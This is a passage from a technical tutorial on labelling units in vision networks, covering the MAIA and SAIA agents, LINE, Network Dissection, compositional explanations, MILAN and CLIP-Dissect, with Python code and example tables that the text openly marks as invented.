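x = torch.rand(1, 3, 224, 224, requires_grad=True)
optimiser = torch.optim.Adam([x], lr=0.02)
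stored = {}

def keep(module, args, output):
    stored["maps"] = output        # no detach, to keep the gradient

handle = model.layer4.register_forward_hook(keep)
for step in range(300):
    dy, dx = torch.randint(-8, 9, (2,)).tolist()
    moved = torch.roll(x, (dy, dx), dims=(2, 3))
    model((moved - mean) / std)
    loss = -stored["maps"][0, 122].mean()
    optimiser.zero_grad()
    loss.backward()
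    optimiser.step()
    with torch.no_grad():
        x.clamp_(0, 1)
handle.remove()
```

The small random shifts discourage fine noise that activates the unit only at exact pixel positions. If the unit outputs zero everywhere on the starting picture, the ReLU makes the gradient zero and the picture never changes. Starting from a photo that already activates the unit, even weakly, avoids this.

An optimised image can reveal a pattern that is missing from the probing dataset. But Zaigrajew and colleagues note that early optimisation methods often produced unrealistic pictures that are hard to interpret. A high activation on such a picture doesn't show that the unit responds to anything similar in real photos. Each run also finds only one way to excite the unit, so it helps to start from several different pictures.

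Newer methods such as DiffExplainer and DEXTER optimise the text prompt of an image generator instead of the pixels. Zaigrajew and colleagues point out that gradients must then pass through the whole generator, which takes a lot of memory and often limits users to older generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.5.

### Generated and edited images

Generating pictures from text is the easiest way to compare concepts. A user can make five pictures of violins and five of guitars, query the unit with all ten, and compare the average activation for each instrument. The two groups will differ in more than the instrument. For example, a generator might put most of its violins in concert halls.

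The generator may also fail to follow part of the prompt. Rott Shaham and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 had trouble assigning attributes to the right objects, and sometimes drew a flag when prompted for a flagpole without one. Generated pictures may also lack a detail that the unit's activation depends on. To test for this, a user can describe a few exemplars, generate pictures from the descriptions and check whether these pictures activate the unit about as strongly as the originals.

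Editing an image gives stronger evidence than generating a new one because most of the picture stays the same. If replacing a dog's collar with fur cuts the unit's activation from 7 to 2, something in the edit caused the drop. The cause may not be the collar, because the editing model could also have changed the dog's face. Subtracting one picture from the other shows where they differ.

Rott Shaham and colleagues used the image editor InstructPix2Pix, which sometimes left an object in place, removed the wrong one or changed too much of the picture. It also struggled with unusual requests, such as replacing a person with a vase. They got better results by asking for a replacement ("replace the bowtie with a plain shirt") than for a removal.

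### MAIA's interface

MAIA, presented at ICML in 2024 and revised in 2025, combines these tests with exemplar search. A vision-language model writes short Python programs, and MAIA's code runs them and returns the results to the model. In these programs, the `System` class represents the unit and the `Tools` class contains everything else.

`System(unit_id, layer_id, model_name)` loads a network and selects a unit. The main calls are:

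| Call | Result |
|---|---|
| `system.neuron(images)` | An activation for each image, and a copy with everything but the most active region darkened |
| `tools.dataset_exemplars(system)` | The 15 ImageNet validation images that activate the unit most, with masks |
| `tools.text2image(prompts)` | One generated picture per prompt |
| `tools.edit_images(prompts, edits)` | Pairs of generated pictures, before and after an edit |
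| `tools.describe_images(images, titles)` | A description of the highlighted region in each picture |
| `tools.summarize_images(images)` | A description of what a group of pictures has in common |
| `tools.log_experiment(...)` | A record that later programs can use |

`system.neuron` returns the maximum of the activation map, so its values are not comparable with the means that the earlier exemplar code stored.

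The description tools use a separate copy of the agent's vision-language model whose input doesn't include the earlier experiments, so its descriptions are less likely to be biased toward the agent's hypothesis. The copy can still make the same visual mistakes as the agent because it is the same model.

The agent loses any result it doesn't record in the log. The log can also show whether new activations reach a threshold from the exemplar search, and include an instruction to keep experimenting if they don't.

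### One round after another

The agent's instructions ask it to list several hypotheses, write an experiment, wait for the results and update the list. It repeats this until it is confident enough to write a description and a short label. The example below shows how such a run might go. All the activations are invented:

| Round | Images | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 exemplars, mostly dogs with collars on lawns | 8.2 |
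| 2 | Five generated dogs with collars on lawns | 7.4 |
| 2 | Five generated dogs on lawns, with no collar in the prompt | 4.1 |
| 2 | Five generated empty lawns | 0.3 |
| 3 | Five new dogs with red collars on lawns | 7.6 |
| 3 | The same five, with the collar edited to plain fur | 2.0 |
| 3 | The same five, with the lawn edited to sand | 7.3 |
| 4 | Five generated horses with halters | 6.9 |
| 4 | Five generated people with scarves | 1.2 |

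The exemplars suggest dogs, collars or grass. In round 2, the empty lawns rule out grass alone. The 4.1 is harder to interpret, and looking at the pictures explains it: two of the five dogs have collars anyway, with activations of 7.2, while the other three score 2.0. Round 3 removes the collar from dogs that have one. A program for this could look like:

```python
def run_experiment(system, tools):
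    breeds = ["beagle", "poodle", "husky", "terrier", "labrador"]
    prompts = [f"a {b} wearing a red collar on a lawn" for b in breeds]
    edits = ["replace the collar with plain fur"] * 5
    images, titles = tools.edit_images(prompts, edits)
    activations, masked = system.neuron(images)
    notes = tools.describe_images(masked, titles)
    tools.log_experiment(activations, masked, titles, notes)
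```

Removing the collar lowers the activation, while removing the lawn hardly changes it. The lawn edit is a control, because it shows that editing a picture doesn't by itself lower the activation. The label "dog collars" fits these results, but the horses in round 4 show that it is too narrow. A better label is "straps on animals' heads or necks", and the next round should test it on cats, cows and dogs in harnesses.

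### The same interface for people

A person can type the same program into a notebook without an agent, because each call takes ordinary Python values and returns numbers, pictures or text. Rott Shaham and colleagues recruited eight interpretability researchers to do this for a quarter of the units that MAIA had described. They gave the researchers the agent's own instructions and asked for descriptions in the same format. The researchers needed a median of 7 interactions per unit, and as many as 39 for some difficult units.

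Because the people and the agent had the same tools, differences between their descriptions mostly reflect which experiments they chose and how they interpreted the results. But only one person labelled each unit, so the study can't show how often two experts would agree.

### Testing something other than a unit

The tools only need a `System` that turns images into numbers and pictures, so a user can replace the unit with one of the network's output classes:

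```python
class ClassSystem:
    def __init__(self, model, prepare, class_id):
        self.model, self.prepare, self.class_id = model, prepare, class_id

    def neuron(self, images):
        batch = torch.stack([self.prepare(im) for im in images])
        with torch.no_grad():
            p = self.model(batch).softmax(dim=1)[:, self.class_id]
        return p.tolist(), images
```

This version returns the original images because a class score has no activation map. `dataset_exemplars` would also need a new ranking by class score. Probabilities depend on all the classes, so the probability of "violin" can fall just because the score for "cello" rose. Returning the raw score avoids this problem.

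Rott Shaham and colleagues used MAIA this way to look for biases in ResNet-152's classes, instructing it to find settings where the class was present but scored low. They describe the results as exploratory and say the method reveals only broad types of failure.

The agent can also take on a new task when only its instructions change. In the dog-breed experiment described earlier, it was told to judge whether each of 50 final-layer units responded to exactly one breed regardless of setting, and to reject any unit it was unsure about. It kept 22 units, and a simple classifier built on them was 83.7% accurate on the scrambled pairings, compared with 77.9% for all 50 and an average of 70.5% for random sets of 22.

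A synthetic unit is a program that imitates a neuron with a known preference, so researchers can check a description of it against the right answer. Rott Shaham and colleagues built theirs from an object detector and a segmentation model. The user supplies a phrase such as "stripes", the detector's confidence serves as the activation, and the segmentation model supplies the mask. Some units respond to either of two concepts, and others respond to one concept only when another is present.

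*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) applies the same approach to biological neurons in monkeys' visual systems. Its agent experiments on a "digital twin", a model that predicts how the real neuron would respond, which makes it practical to test millions of images. The accuracy of the resulting descriptions is limited by the accuracy of the twin's predictions.

### Which tools mattered

To find out how much each tool contributed, Rott Shaham and colleagues reran MAIA on the quarter of units that people had also labelled, about 25 per network. They tried the agent with exemplars but no generated images, with generated images but no exemplars, and with DALL-E 3 in place of Stable Diffusion. They scored each description by generating images that should excite the unit and neutral images that should not. The table gives the average activation on the first group minus the average on the second:

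| Network | ImageNet exemplars | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1.99 | 2.23 | 3.11 |
| DINO | 1.85 | 2.21 | 2.15 |
| CLIP | 0.44 | 1.87 | 2.44 |

The published table labels its columns only by image source, so it is unclear whether the last two include exemplars. Rott Shaham and colleagues report that the full set of tools did better than exemplars alone or generated images alone.

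They also conclude that a better image generator improves the agent, but DALL-E 3 helped with only two of the three networks. The scoring also used DALL-E 3, so part of the gain may come from testing hypotheses and scoring labels on images in the same style. The clearest result is for CLIP, where descriptions based on exemplars alone barely separated the two groups.

### How the agent went wrong

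Some of MAIA's errors came from its tools. If the agent requests an edit that removes a bowtie and the bowtie is still there, the unchanged activation looks like evidence that bowties don't affect the unit. The agent can look at the edited image, but Rott Shaham and colleagues found that failed edits sometimes led it to wrong labels.

Other errors came from the agent's reasoning. In one run, a single generated underwater picture activated the unit more than any exemplar had. The agent stopped and gave a label that fitted this picture, without testing whether something more general explained the activation. Rott Shaham and colleagues call this confirmation bias, and also warn that MAIA draws conclusions from too few images.

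The instructions may have contributed, because they tell the agent to update its hypotheses only if the new activations are higher than in earlier experiments. This favours whichever picture has the highest activation, even though low activations are often the best evidence that a hypothesis is wrong.

The original agent ran on GPT-4V, which is several generations old, so its reasoning is weak evidence of what a current model would do. Rott Shaham and colleagues tried two free alternatives, LLaVA-NeXT and Gemini 1.0 Pro, with much worse results. Gemini once reported an activation of 14.21 for a nonexistent picture of a cat. A newer model is less likely to invent a result, but it would still be limited by an image editor that ignores instructions.

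### How many images to use

With one picture of each kind, the picture with the feature will score higher half the time even if the feature has no effect. Suppose instead there are $n$ independent pictures with the feature and $n$ without. If it has no effect, the chance that every picture in the first group beats every picture in the second is

$$\frac{n!\,n!}{(2n)!},$$

which is 1 in 20 for three pictures per group and 1 in 252 for five.

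The relevant measure for edited pairs is how often the activation falls after the edit. If an edit is equally likely to raise or lower the activation, all five pairs in a set of five will show a fall about 3% of the time. Someone who tests ten wrong hypotheses this way has a 27% chance of seeing at least one pass. With ten pairs, all ten will show a fall only 0.1% of the time, and nine or more will about 1% of the time.

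A reasonable rule is to use five images per group while exploring and to test the final label with:

- ten new images that have the feature, from ten different starting pictures
- the same ten with the feature edited out
- the same ten with an unrelated edit of about the same size

The label passes if the activation falls in at least nine of the ten feature edits and falls much more than it does in the unrelated edits. The size of the fall also matters, because a unit whose activation drops only from 7.6 to 7.3 each time does respond to the feature, but something else mainly excites it.

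The user should check every picture before seeing its activation, replace any that the generator or editor got wrong, and report how many they replaced. Discarding pictures after seeing the activations makes it too easy to keep only those that fit the label.

### Later agents

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) adds a similar test to MAIA's interface. Its agent, SAIA, looks for features that a classifier or object detector relies on, such as a background that usually accompanies an object. SAIA works on output scores, so its results may not carry over to units inside a network.

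Once SAIA reaches a conclusion, another language model writes prompts for ten images that should score high and ten that should score low. If the two groups' scores are too close, SAIA gets the results back and starts another round. It can run up to ten rounds, but most runs stop after two to four. SAIA can also use variables from earlier programs, whereas MAIA could only reuse results it had logged.

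Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 artificial models with known biases. Its conclusions predicted high and low scores more accurately over successive rounds, and ended up more accurate than those of a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and language model. They also beat the best of ten such agents, so the gain wasn't just from having more attempts. But SAIA revises its answers using nearly the same test that measured this improvement. When a language model compared the conclusions with the true biases, SAIA's advantage was smaller. On models with strong biases, the language model chose SAIA's answers 59% to 62% of the time, depending on the competing method, where 50% would mean no difference.

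The difference was larger for models with two biases. SAIA found both biases in four of five models that required two features at once, such as a wooden bench on a beach. It found both in only one of five models that responded to either feature, perhaps because it stopped after finding the first. The MAIA-style agent never found both. A polysemantic unit also responds to any of several features, so missing the second one remains a serious weakness for describing units.

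SAIA also did worse on unusual biases, such as a detector that responds more strongly to aprons on men. Li and colleagues think the language model's priors are the likely reason.

Ten rounds cost about $3 in model fees, and each round takes 10 to 20 minutes on one graphics card. If inner units needed two to four rounds each at the same cost and speed, describing all 2,048 units in layer 4 would cost $1,200 to $2,500 and take one to four months on a single card.

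*AnyBottle* uses MAIA's interface to label the concepts found by sparse autoencoders and by classifiers that make decisions through named concepts. It replaces GPT-4V with vision-language models that run locally and have limited context windows. The agent's instructions are to use only one to three prompts or edits per program and to finish after 25 rounds. The agent therefore has to repeat a test over several rounds to get enough images. *AnyBottle*'s editing tool accepts existing images, so the agent can edit a real exemplar, whereas MAIA's tool, as specified, starts from a text prompt.

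Zaigrajew and colleagues argue that agents like MAIA and its 2025 successor OpenMAIA are needlessly complex. Their method, LINE, doesn't edit images or write programs. It keeps a scoreboard of concepts, starting with five ImageNet classes that activate the unit strongly and five random ones. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the scoreboard and proposes a new concept. An image generator makes five pictures of it, and the unit's mean activation on them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model proposes a broader concept that covers the top three, and the highest-scoring concept becomes the label. For one unit, the search moved from "pool table" to "weightlifting".

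For 100 units from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a new image generated from LINE's label activated the unit more than a control image 97% of the time, compared with 88% for the best older method tested. This test suits LINE, which chooses labels by how strongly images generated from them activate the unit. A second test measured how closely a unit's activations followed each image's similarity to the label. On that test, an older method, Describe-and-Dissect, did better than LINE on both networks trained on the Places365 scene dataset.

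LINE can find candidate labels with only about a hundred generated pictures per unit. But because it never edits a picture, it can't separate a concept from whatever usually appears with it. A user could run LINE first and then test its top concepts with edited pairs.

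## Labelling units from human-annotated datasets

Older methods label units using human annotations, whereas LINE and MAIA get their labels from general-purpose language models. Some of the older methods compare a unit's masks with image regions that people have outlined and named. Others train a model to describe units, using sentences that people have written about them.

### Network Dissection

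Bau and colleagues developed the masking method described earlier to compare masks with human annotations. They merged five annotated image collections into a dataset called Broden, which covers 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 object parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and a pixel can have several, such as "cat", "leg" and "black".

The method scores a unit against a concept by intersection over union (IoU):

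$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|},$$

where $M$ is the unit's mask for an image, $L$ is the region with the concept's label, and the sums run over the dataset. Suppose a unit's masks cover 10,000 pixels in total. These are invented results for three concepts:

| Concept | Pixels with this label | Of these, inside the masks | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 40,000 | 6,000 | 44,000 | 0.136 |
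| Grass | 300,000 | 3,000 | 307,000 | 0.010 |
| Collar | 2,000 | 1,500 | 10,500 | 0.143 |

Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for any concept with an IoU above 0.04, and label it with the highest-scoring concept. This unit gets the label "collar", although 60% of its active pixels are on dogs and only 15% on collars, so the next-highest-scoring concepts are also worth checking.

IoU also penalises common concepts. The threshold selects only about 0.5% of positions, so a concept that covers 5% of all pixels can't score much above 0.1 even if every active pixel falls on it. A concept that covers more than about 12.5% can't reach 0.04.

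To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed people each unit's top 15 image regions and asked whether a phrase described most of them. The test used AlexNet, an early image classifier, and only units that people had already found interpretable. In the last convolutional layer, people accepted 71% of Network Dissection's labels and 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted 82% of the human-written labels but 37% of Network Dissection's, because Broden's colours and textures didn't cover what many of those units detect.

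Another experiment tested whether it makes sense to label single units. Bau and colleagues randomly mixed the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer into 256 new directions, which preserves all the layer's information. The new directions detected 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units. Single units are therefore much better candidates for labels than random directions, though some other set of directions may be better.

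### Logical combinations of concepts

A single concept often describes a unit poorly. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. In code, this only changes the mask for the concept:

```python
def iou(unit, concept):     # boolean masks for the whole dataset
    return ((unit & concept).sum() / (unit | concept).sum()).item()

iou(unit, water)
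iou(unit, (water | river) & ~blue)
```

With 1,105 concepts, there are about 12 billion ways to combine three, so the method uses beam search instead of trying them all. The search scores each concept on its own and keeps the best ten. It then extends each of these with every other concept, keeps the ten best formulas, and repeats.

Mu and Andreas tested logical formulas of concepts as labels for units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. Network Dissection labels unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula with ten concepts raises the IoU to 0.17. It includes tennis courts, baseball fields and volleyball courts but excludes football fields. The unit seems to detect sports grounds in general. Across the layer, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten.

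Part of that rise is automatic, because a longer formula can always do at least as well as a shorter one. Suppose a formula has an IoU of $r$, and adding a concept with OR brings in $a$ new pixels where the unit is active and $b$ where it isn't. The IoU rises whenever

$$\frac{a}{b} > r.$$

At an IoU of 0.05, adding a concept with OR raises the score even if the unit is inactive on 19 of every 20 pixels the concept adds. A long chain of concepts joined by OR can therefore include some that have little to do with the unit.

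Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts. A unit's formula alone is often not enough to tell which group it belongs to. For example, the images showed that one unit detects vertical rails. Broden doesn't have that concept, so the unit's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which makes it look polysemantic.

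Beam search can also miss the best formula, because it drops combinations whose first parts score low. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed a search that calculates the highest IoU each partial formula could still reach and discards those that can't lead to the best formula. It finds the best formula in about the same time as beam search. They found that 10 to 40% of beam-search results were not optimal when the concepts overlapped. The optimal formula is still only the one with the highest IoU for a given dataset and vocabulary.

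Both methods also use only a unit's highest activations by default. According to *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), a later version called Clustered Compositional Explanations explains lower ranges as well.

The fixed vocabulary is harder to overcome, because adding a concept such as "vertical rails" to Broden would require someone to outline rails in many images. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) replaces human annotations with a segmentation model that finds regions matching a text description. This lets users choose their own concepts, but the labels depend on the segmentation model's accuracy.

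### How MILAN chooses a description

MILAN (mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons) describes each unit with a generated phrase or sentence instead of a label from a list. It takes the unit's top 15 images and masks each one to show only the region where the activation exceeds the unit's 99th percentile. Network Dissection uses the 99.5th percentile, so MILAN's threshold selects about twice as many positions.

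Two models then score possible descriptions. A captioner estimates $p(d \mid E)$, the probability that a person would write description $d$ for the exemplars $E$. A language model estimates $p(d)$, the probability that a person would write $d$ regardless of the unit. The description with the highest $p(d \mid E)$ tends to be correct but vague. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, the paper that introduced MILAN, gives the example of an AlexNet unit that responds to text on screens but that people described more generally.

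MILAN therefore takes 50 candidates from the captioner and picks the one with the highest score:

$$\log p(d \mid E) - 0.2 \log p(d).$$

The second term favours descriptions that are rare for other units. The table shows invented probabilities for three candidates, with the score at three different weights for that term:

| Description | $p(d \mid E)$ | $p(d)$ | Weight 0 | Weight 0.2 | Weight 1 |
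|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text | 0.10 | 0.05 | **−2.30** | −1.70 | 0.69 |
| text on screens | 0.08 | 0.001 | −2.53 | **−1.14** | 4.38 |
| screens text glowing | 0.005 | 0.00001 | −5.30 | −3.00 | **6.21** |

With no penalty, "text" scores highest. At a weight of 0.2, "text on screens" scores highest because it is 50 times rarer overall but only slightly less probable for these images. At full weight, the clumsy third phrase scores highest only because it is so rare. The paper reports that full weight tends to produce awkward descriptions because it penalises common function words such as "the".

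A separate ResNet-101 with fixed weights processes the 15 images, and the captioner receives its features from the masked regions at five depths. The target network's activations only determine the images and masks, so the same captioner works for any network that can supply them.

### The annotations behind MILAN

The captioner and language model both learn from MILANNOTATIONS, a collection of descriptions of about 20,000 units in seven networks:

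| Network | Trained on | Units |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 1,152 |
| AlexNet | Places365 | 1,376 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 3,904 |
| ResNet-152 | Places365 | 3,904 |
| BigGAN, an image generator | ImageNet | 3,744 |
| BigGAN | Places365 | 4,992 |
| DINO, a vision transformer | ImageNet | 1,200 |

The project page gives the total as 17,000, but the table in the paper adds up to 20,272. For each unit, three people viewed its 15 masked images and each summarised in one sentence what the highlighted regions showed.

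The ResNet-152 rows cover every channel in layer 4, so three people have already described unit 122 in that layer. Anyone using those descriptions with the code in the earlier sections should first check that the exemplars match, since the weights may differ.

The annotators earned $0.08 per description and spent about 30 seconds on each. At that rate, the whole dataset cost about $4,900 in pay and took around 500 hours of work. Once trained, MILAN needs no further training, so users need new annotations only if their network is too different from the seven in the dataset.

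### Agreement with human descriptions

MILAN was tested by training it on six of the networks and comparing its descriptions of the seventh with the human ones. The comparison used BERTScore, which matches the words in two texts by how similar their representations in a language model are. Identical texts score 1, and on the scale used here, unrelated texts score around 0.

| Network left out of training | Compositional Explanations | Network Dissection | Captioner alone | MILAN |
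|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| ResNet-152, Places365 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

MILAN scored highest every time, and adding the penalty on common descriptions gave better scores than using the captioner alone. The comparison with the older methods is less fair, because MILAN learned to write like the annotators, while Compositional Explanations produces logical formulas that look nothing like their sentences. A score of 0.01 for Compositional Explanations therefore doesn't show that its formulas were wrong. It also had a smaller vocabulary than Network Dissection in this test and used at most three concepts per formula.

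The human descriptions are also an unreliable standard. On the same measure, annotators' agreement with each other averaged only 0.21 for the ImageNet ResNet-152 and 0.17 for the Places365 one. MILAN's scores are higher than both, but this does not mean it describes units better than people do, because short, general phrases may agree moderately well with many different sentences. MILAN's descriptions in the transfer tests below averaged 2.7 words, compared with 4.5 for the annotators.

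Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, found that giving every unit the label "depictions" matched the human descriptions in MILANNOTATIONS better than any labelling method they tested. They concluded that the dataset is too unreliable to rank labelling methods.

Bai and colleagues also asked people to rate labels from 1 to 5 while looking at each unit's top ten images. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, MILAN averaged 3.21 and Network Dissection 3.14. On a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, Network Dissection averaged 3.33 and MILAN 3.14. Bai and colleagues had no obvious reason to favour Network Dissection over MILAN, although they were promoting a rival method. These similar ratings suggest that MILAN's large lead in BERTScore comes partly from matching the annotators' style.

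### What to expect on a new network

MILAN's developers also trained it on some kinds of network and tested it on others:

| Trained on | Tested on | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | AlexNet | 0.35 |
| AlexNet | ResNet-152 | 0.28 |
| All convolutional networks | Vision transformer | 0.34 |
| ImageNet networks | Places365 networks | 0.30 |
| Places365 networks | ImageNet networks | 0.33 |
| Classifiers | BigGAN | 0.34 |
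| BigGAN | Classifiers | 0.27 |

The result for the vision transformer is encouraging, because the captioner was trained only on convolutional units but did about as well on the transformer's units as on many convolutional ones. The gap between the two transfer directions for AlexNet and ResNet-152 is harder to interpret, because ResNet-152 provides three times as many annotated units for training, and people also agree less about its units, so any describer would probably score lower on them.

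Annotating some of a new network's own units doesn't always help much. After training on 90% of the units in the ImageNet ResNet-152, MILAN scored 0.35 on the rest, the same as when it had trained only on the other six networks. For AlexNet on Places365, training on that network's own units raised the score from 0.37 to 0.47.

All seven networks learned from ordinary photos of objects and scenes, so these tests support using MILAN on another ImageNet classifier but provide little evidence about using it on a network for X-rays or satellite images. Bai and colleagues call MILAN brittle and say it often performs poorly outside its training data.

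MILAN also makes mistakes on ordinary photos. It described a unit that responds to brass instruments as responding to noodle dishes. For other unfamiliar concepts it gave vague answers such as "similar color patterns", and sometimes it described the surroundings instead of the highlighted region. These errors can sound as fluent as correct descriptions, so users should check important labels against the exemplars.

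It also helps to prepare those exemplars the way MILAN's developers did, because cropped images or much larger masks would differ from the captioner's training inputs, even if the target network is familiar.

### Searching, auditing and editing with descriptions

When every unit has a description, a user can search a network by keyword. MILAN's developers used this to audit classifiers trained on a version of ImageNet with blurred faces. They used MILAN to describe units in 12 of these models and in the same 12 architectures trained on the original images, then searched the descriptions for words such as "face", "nose" and "eyes". After checking the matches by hand, they found 213 face units in the models trained on the original images and 142 in those trained on blurred faces.

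Blurring reduced the number of face units by a third but didn't eliminate them. Some of those that remained seemed to respond more strongly to women's faces or Asian faces. The manual check removes false matches, but the search misses any face unit that MILAN described in different words, so the true numbers could be higher.

The editing experiment used a ResNet-18 trained on ten ImageNet classes. Half the training images had the correct class name written in the corner, so the network learned to rely on text. On test images with random class names in the corner, its accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% on images without misleading text.

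1. MILAN described all 1,024 units examined, and 300 descriptions contained "text", "word" or "letter".
2. The researchers switched off each of these units in turn and measured the effect on accuracy, using validation images that resembled the training set.
3. They then switched the text units off cumulatively, starting with those that mattered least for validation accuracy.

Switching off 13 units raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 percentage points, a little under half of the gap. Ranking all 1,024 units in the same way but without the descriptions gave a gain of less than one point, so the descriptions did help to find the right units.

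The figure of 4.9 is somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the misleading test images to decide when to stop. Someone with only the validation images would have stopped at 8 units and gained 3.1 points.

Descriptions can also help find units that make a classifier easy to fool. MILAN described one unit in another ResNet-18 as "animals, vehicles, and vases". The researchers pasted a military vehicle into an unrelated photo, and the network classified the result as "amphibian". ImageNet's "amphibian" class means an amphibious vehicle, so this mistake is less strange than it sounds, although the paper presents it as confusion between vehicles and animals.

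MILAN's developers switched off units in a ResNet-18 based on the wording of the units' descriptions. Accuracy fell faster when they switched off units whose descriptions had many adjectives or prepositions than when they switched off random units. Switching off units whose descriptions mentioned very different things reduced accuracy less than switching off random ones.

### Newer trained describers

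A few later methods also train a describer for vision units, but they differ in what they learn from and whether they can transfer to a new network.

LaViSE, from *Explaining Deep Convolutional Neural Networks via Latent Visual-Semantic Filter Attention* (2022), learns from images with outlined and named regions, much like Network Dissection. It trains a model to connect the target network's features with word embeddings, lists of numbers that place words with similar meanings close together. It can then choose a nearby word that never appeared as a label in its training images, so it is less limited by the fixed vocabulary.

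*DeViL* (Dani, Rio-Torto and colleagues, 2023) trains a small network that translates vision features into a prompt for an existing language model. DeViL can learn from ordinary captioned photos, which are far easier to collect than descriptions of units. Trained this way, it describes what a layer represents at one position in one image, so a user who wants to label a unit still has to work out what its exemplars have in common.

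Dani and colleagues also trained DeViL on MILANNOTATIONS and repeated MILAN's 13 transfer and within-network tests. DeViL's average BERTScore was 0.382, compared with 0.362 for MILAN. ClipCap, a general captioning method, scored 0.381 after the same training, so most of the gain probably came from the newer captioner. DeViL led ClipCap more clearly on other measures of text similarity.

LaViSE and the caption-trained version of DeViL are both trained on the target network's features, so they must be retrained for each new target. Dani and colleagues report that this training takes about 24 hours on one A100 graphics card. MILAN doesn't need retraining because it takes images and masks as input instead.

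*MAMI* (2024) replaces MILAN's single attention mechanism with several, a change intended to improve performance on datasets with long descriptions. Since then, research on labelling vision units has largely moved to methods that don't train a describer, such as Zaigrajew and colleagues' LINE.

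## Labelling units with general-purpose pretrained models

MILAN uses a captioner trained to describe a unit's exemplars in words. Existing models that connect images with text can do this without any human descriptions of units.

### Choosing a word from a list

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training the two encoders together gives an image and its caption similar embeddings. The similarity between an image's embedding and a word's embedding therefore roughly measures how well the word fits the image.

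CLIP-Dissect, by Oikarinen and Weng, labels a unit in three steps:

1. Use CLIP to compute the similarity $P_{x,t}$ between every image $x$ in the probing dataset and every word $t$ on a list.
2. Run the same images through the target network and record the unit's pooled activations.
3. Choose the word whose similarities best match the activations.

The images need no labels, and the list can be any text file. Oikarinen and Weng mostly use 20,000 common English words.

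The third step is the hard one. Cosine similarity between the activations and a word's column of $P$ works poorly, probably because the many images that barely activate the unit count for too much. The best function tested, SoftWPMI, uses only the 100 images that activate the unit most. It first turns each image's similarities into probabilities:

$$p(t \mid x) = \frac{e^{10P_{x,t}}}{\sum_s e^{10P_{x,s}}}.$$

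It then computes how well the word matches unit $u$'s top images and compares that with the average for all units $C$ in the layer:

$$m_u(t) = \prod_x \bigl[1 - w_u(x)\,(1 - p(t \mid x))\bigr], \qquad \text{score}_u(t) = \log \frac{m_u(t)}{\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C} m_j(t)}.$$

The weight $w_u(x)$ is 0.998 for the top image, falls evenly to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for the rest. Because the weight stays below 1, a single image that doesn't fit the word can't reduce the match to zero. Dividing by the layer's average has the same purpose as MILAN's penalty on common descriptions.

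Here is a small invented example with four photos and three words, where only the top three photos count:

| Photo | Activation | Weight | dog | animal | grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a lawn | 9.0 | 0.998 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Dog on a sofa | 8.1 | 0.984 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Dog on a beach | 7.7 | 0.970 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Empty lawn | 0.3 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.30 |

For the dog on the sofa, the probabilities are 0.43, 0.47 and 0.10. Multiplying the terms for the top three photos gives each word's match:

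| Word | Match | Average match in the layer (invented) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.064 | 0.020 | 1.17 |
| animal | 0.078 | 0.050 | 0.44 |
| grass | 0.006 | 0.010 | −0.50 |

"Animal" fits the photos slightly better than "dog", but it also fits many other units, so this unit gets the label "dog".

The code below labels all of layer 4. It uses `pooled` from the exemplar search and assumes that `image_emb` and `word_emb` hold CLIP's embeddings, scaled to length 1:

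```python
import math

weight = torch.linspace(0.998, 0.97, 100)[:, None]
top = pooled.topk(100, dim=0).indices              # 100 by 2,048
match = []
for u in range(2048):
    p = (10 * image_emb[top[:, u]] @ word_emb.T).softmax(dim=1)
    match.append(torch.log1p(weight * (p - 1)).sum(dim=0))
match = torch.stack(match)                         # 2,048 by 20,000
score = match - (match.logsumexp(dim=0) - math.log(2048))
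label_ids = score.argmax(dim=1)
```

#### How accurate the words are

A classifier's output units can be used to test labelling methods, since the correct label for each unit is its class name. On the 1,000 output units of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, CLIP-Dissect was correct 95% of the time, compared with 15.9% for cosine similarity.

The 95% comes from an easy version of the task, in which the word list contained exactly the 1,000 class names. The list of 20,000 common words lacked many of those names, so Oikarinen and Weng measured how close in meaning each label was to the true name. On a scale where identical texts score 1, CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.53, compared with 0.30 for Network Dissection and 0.28 for MILAN. Output units are also easier to label than hidden ones, because training pushes each output unit to respond to a single class.

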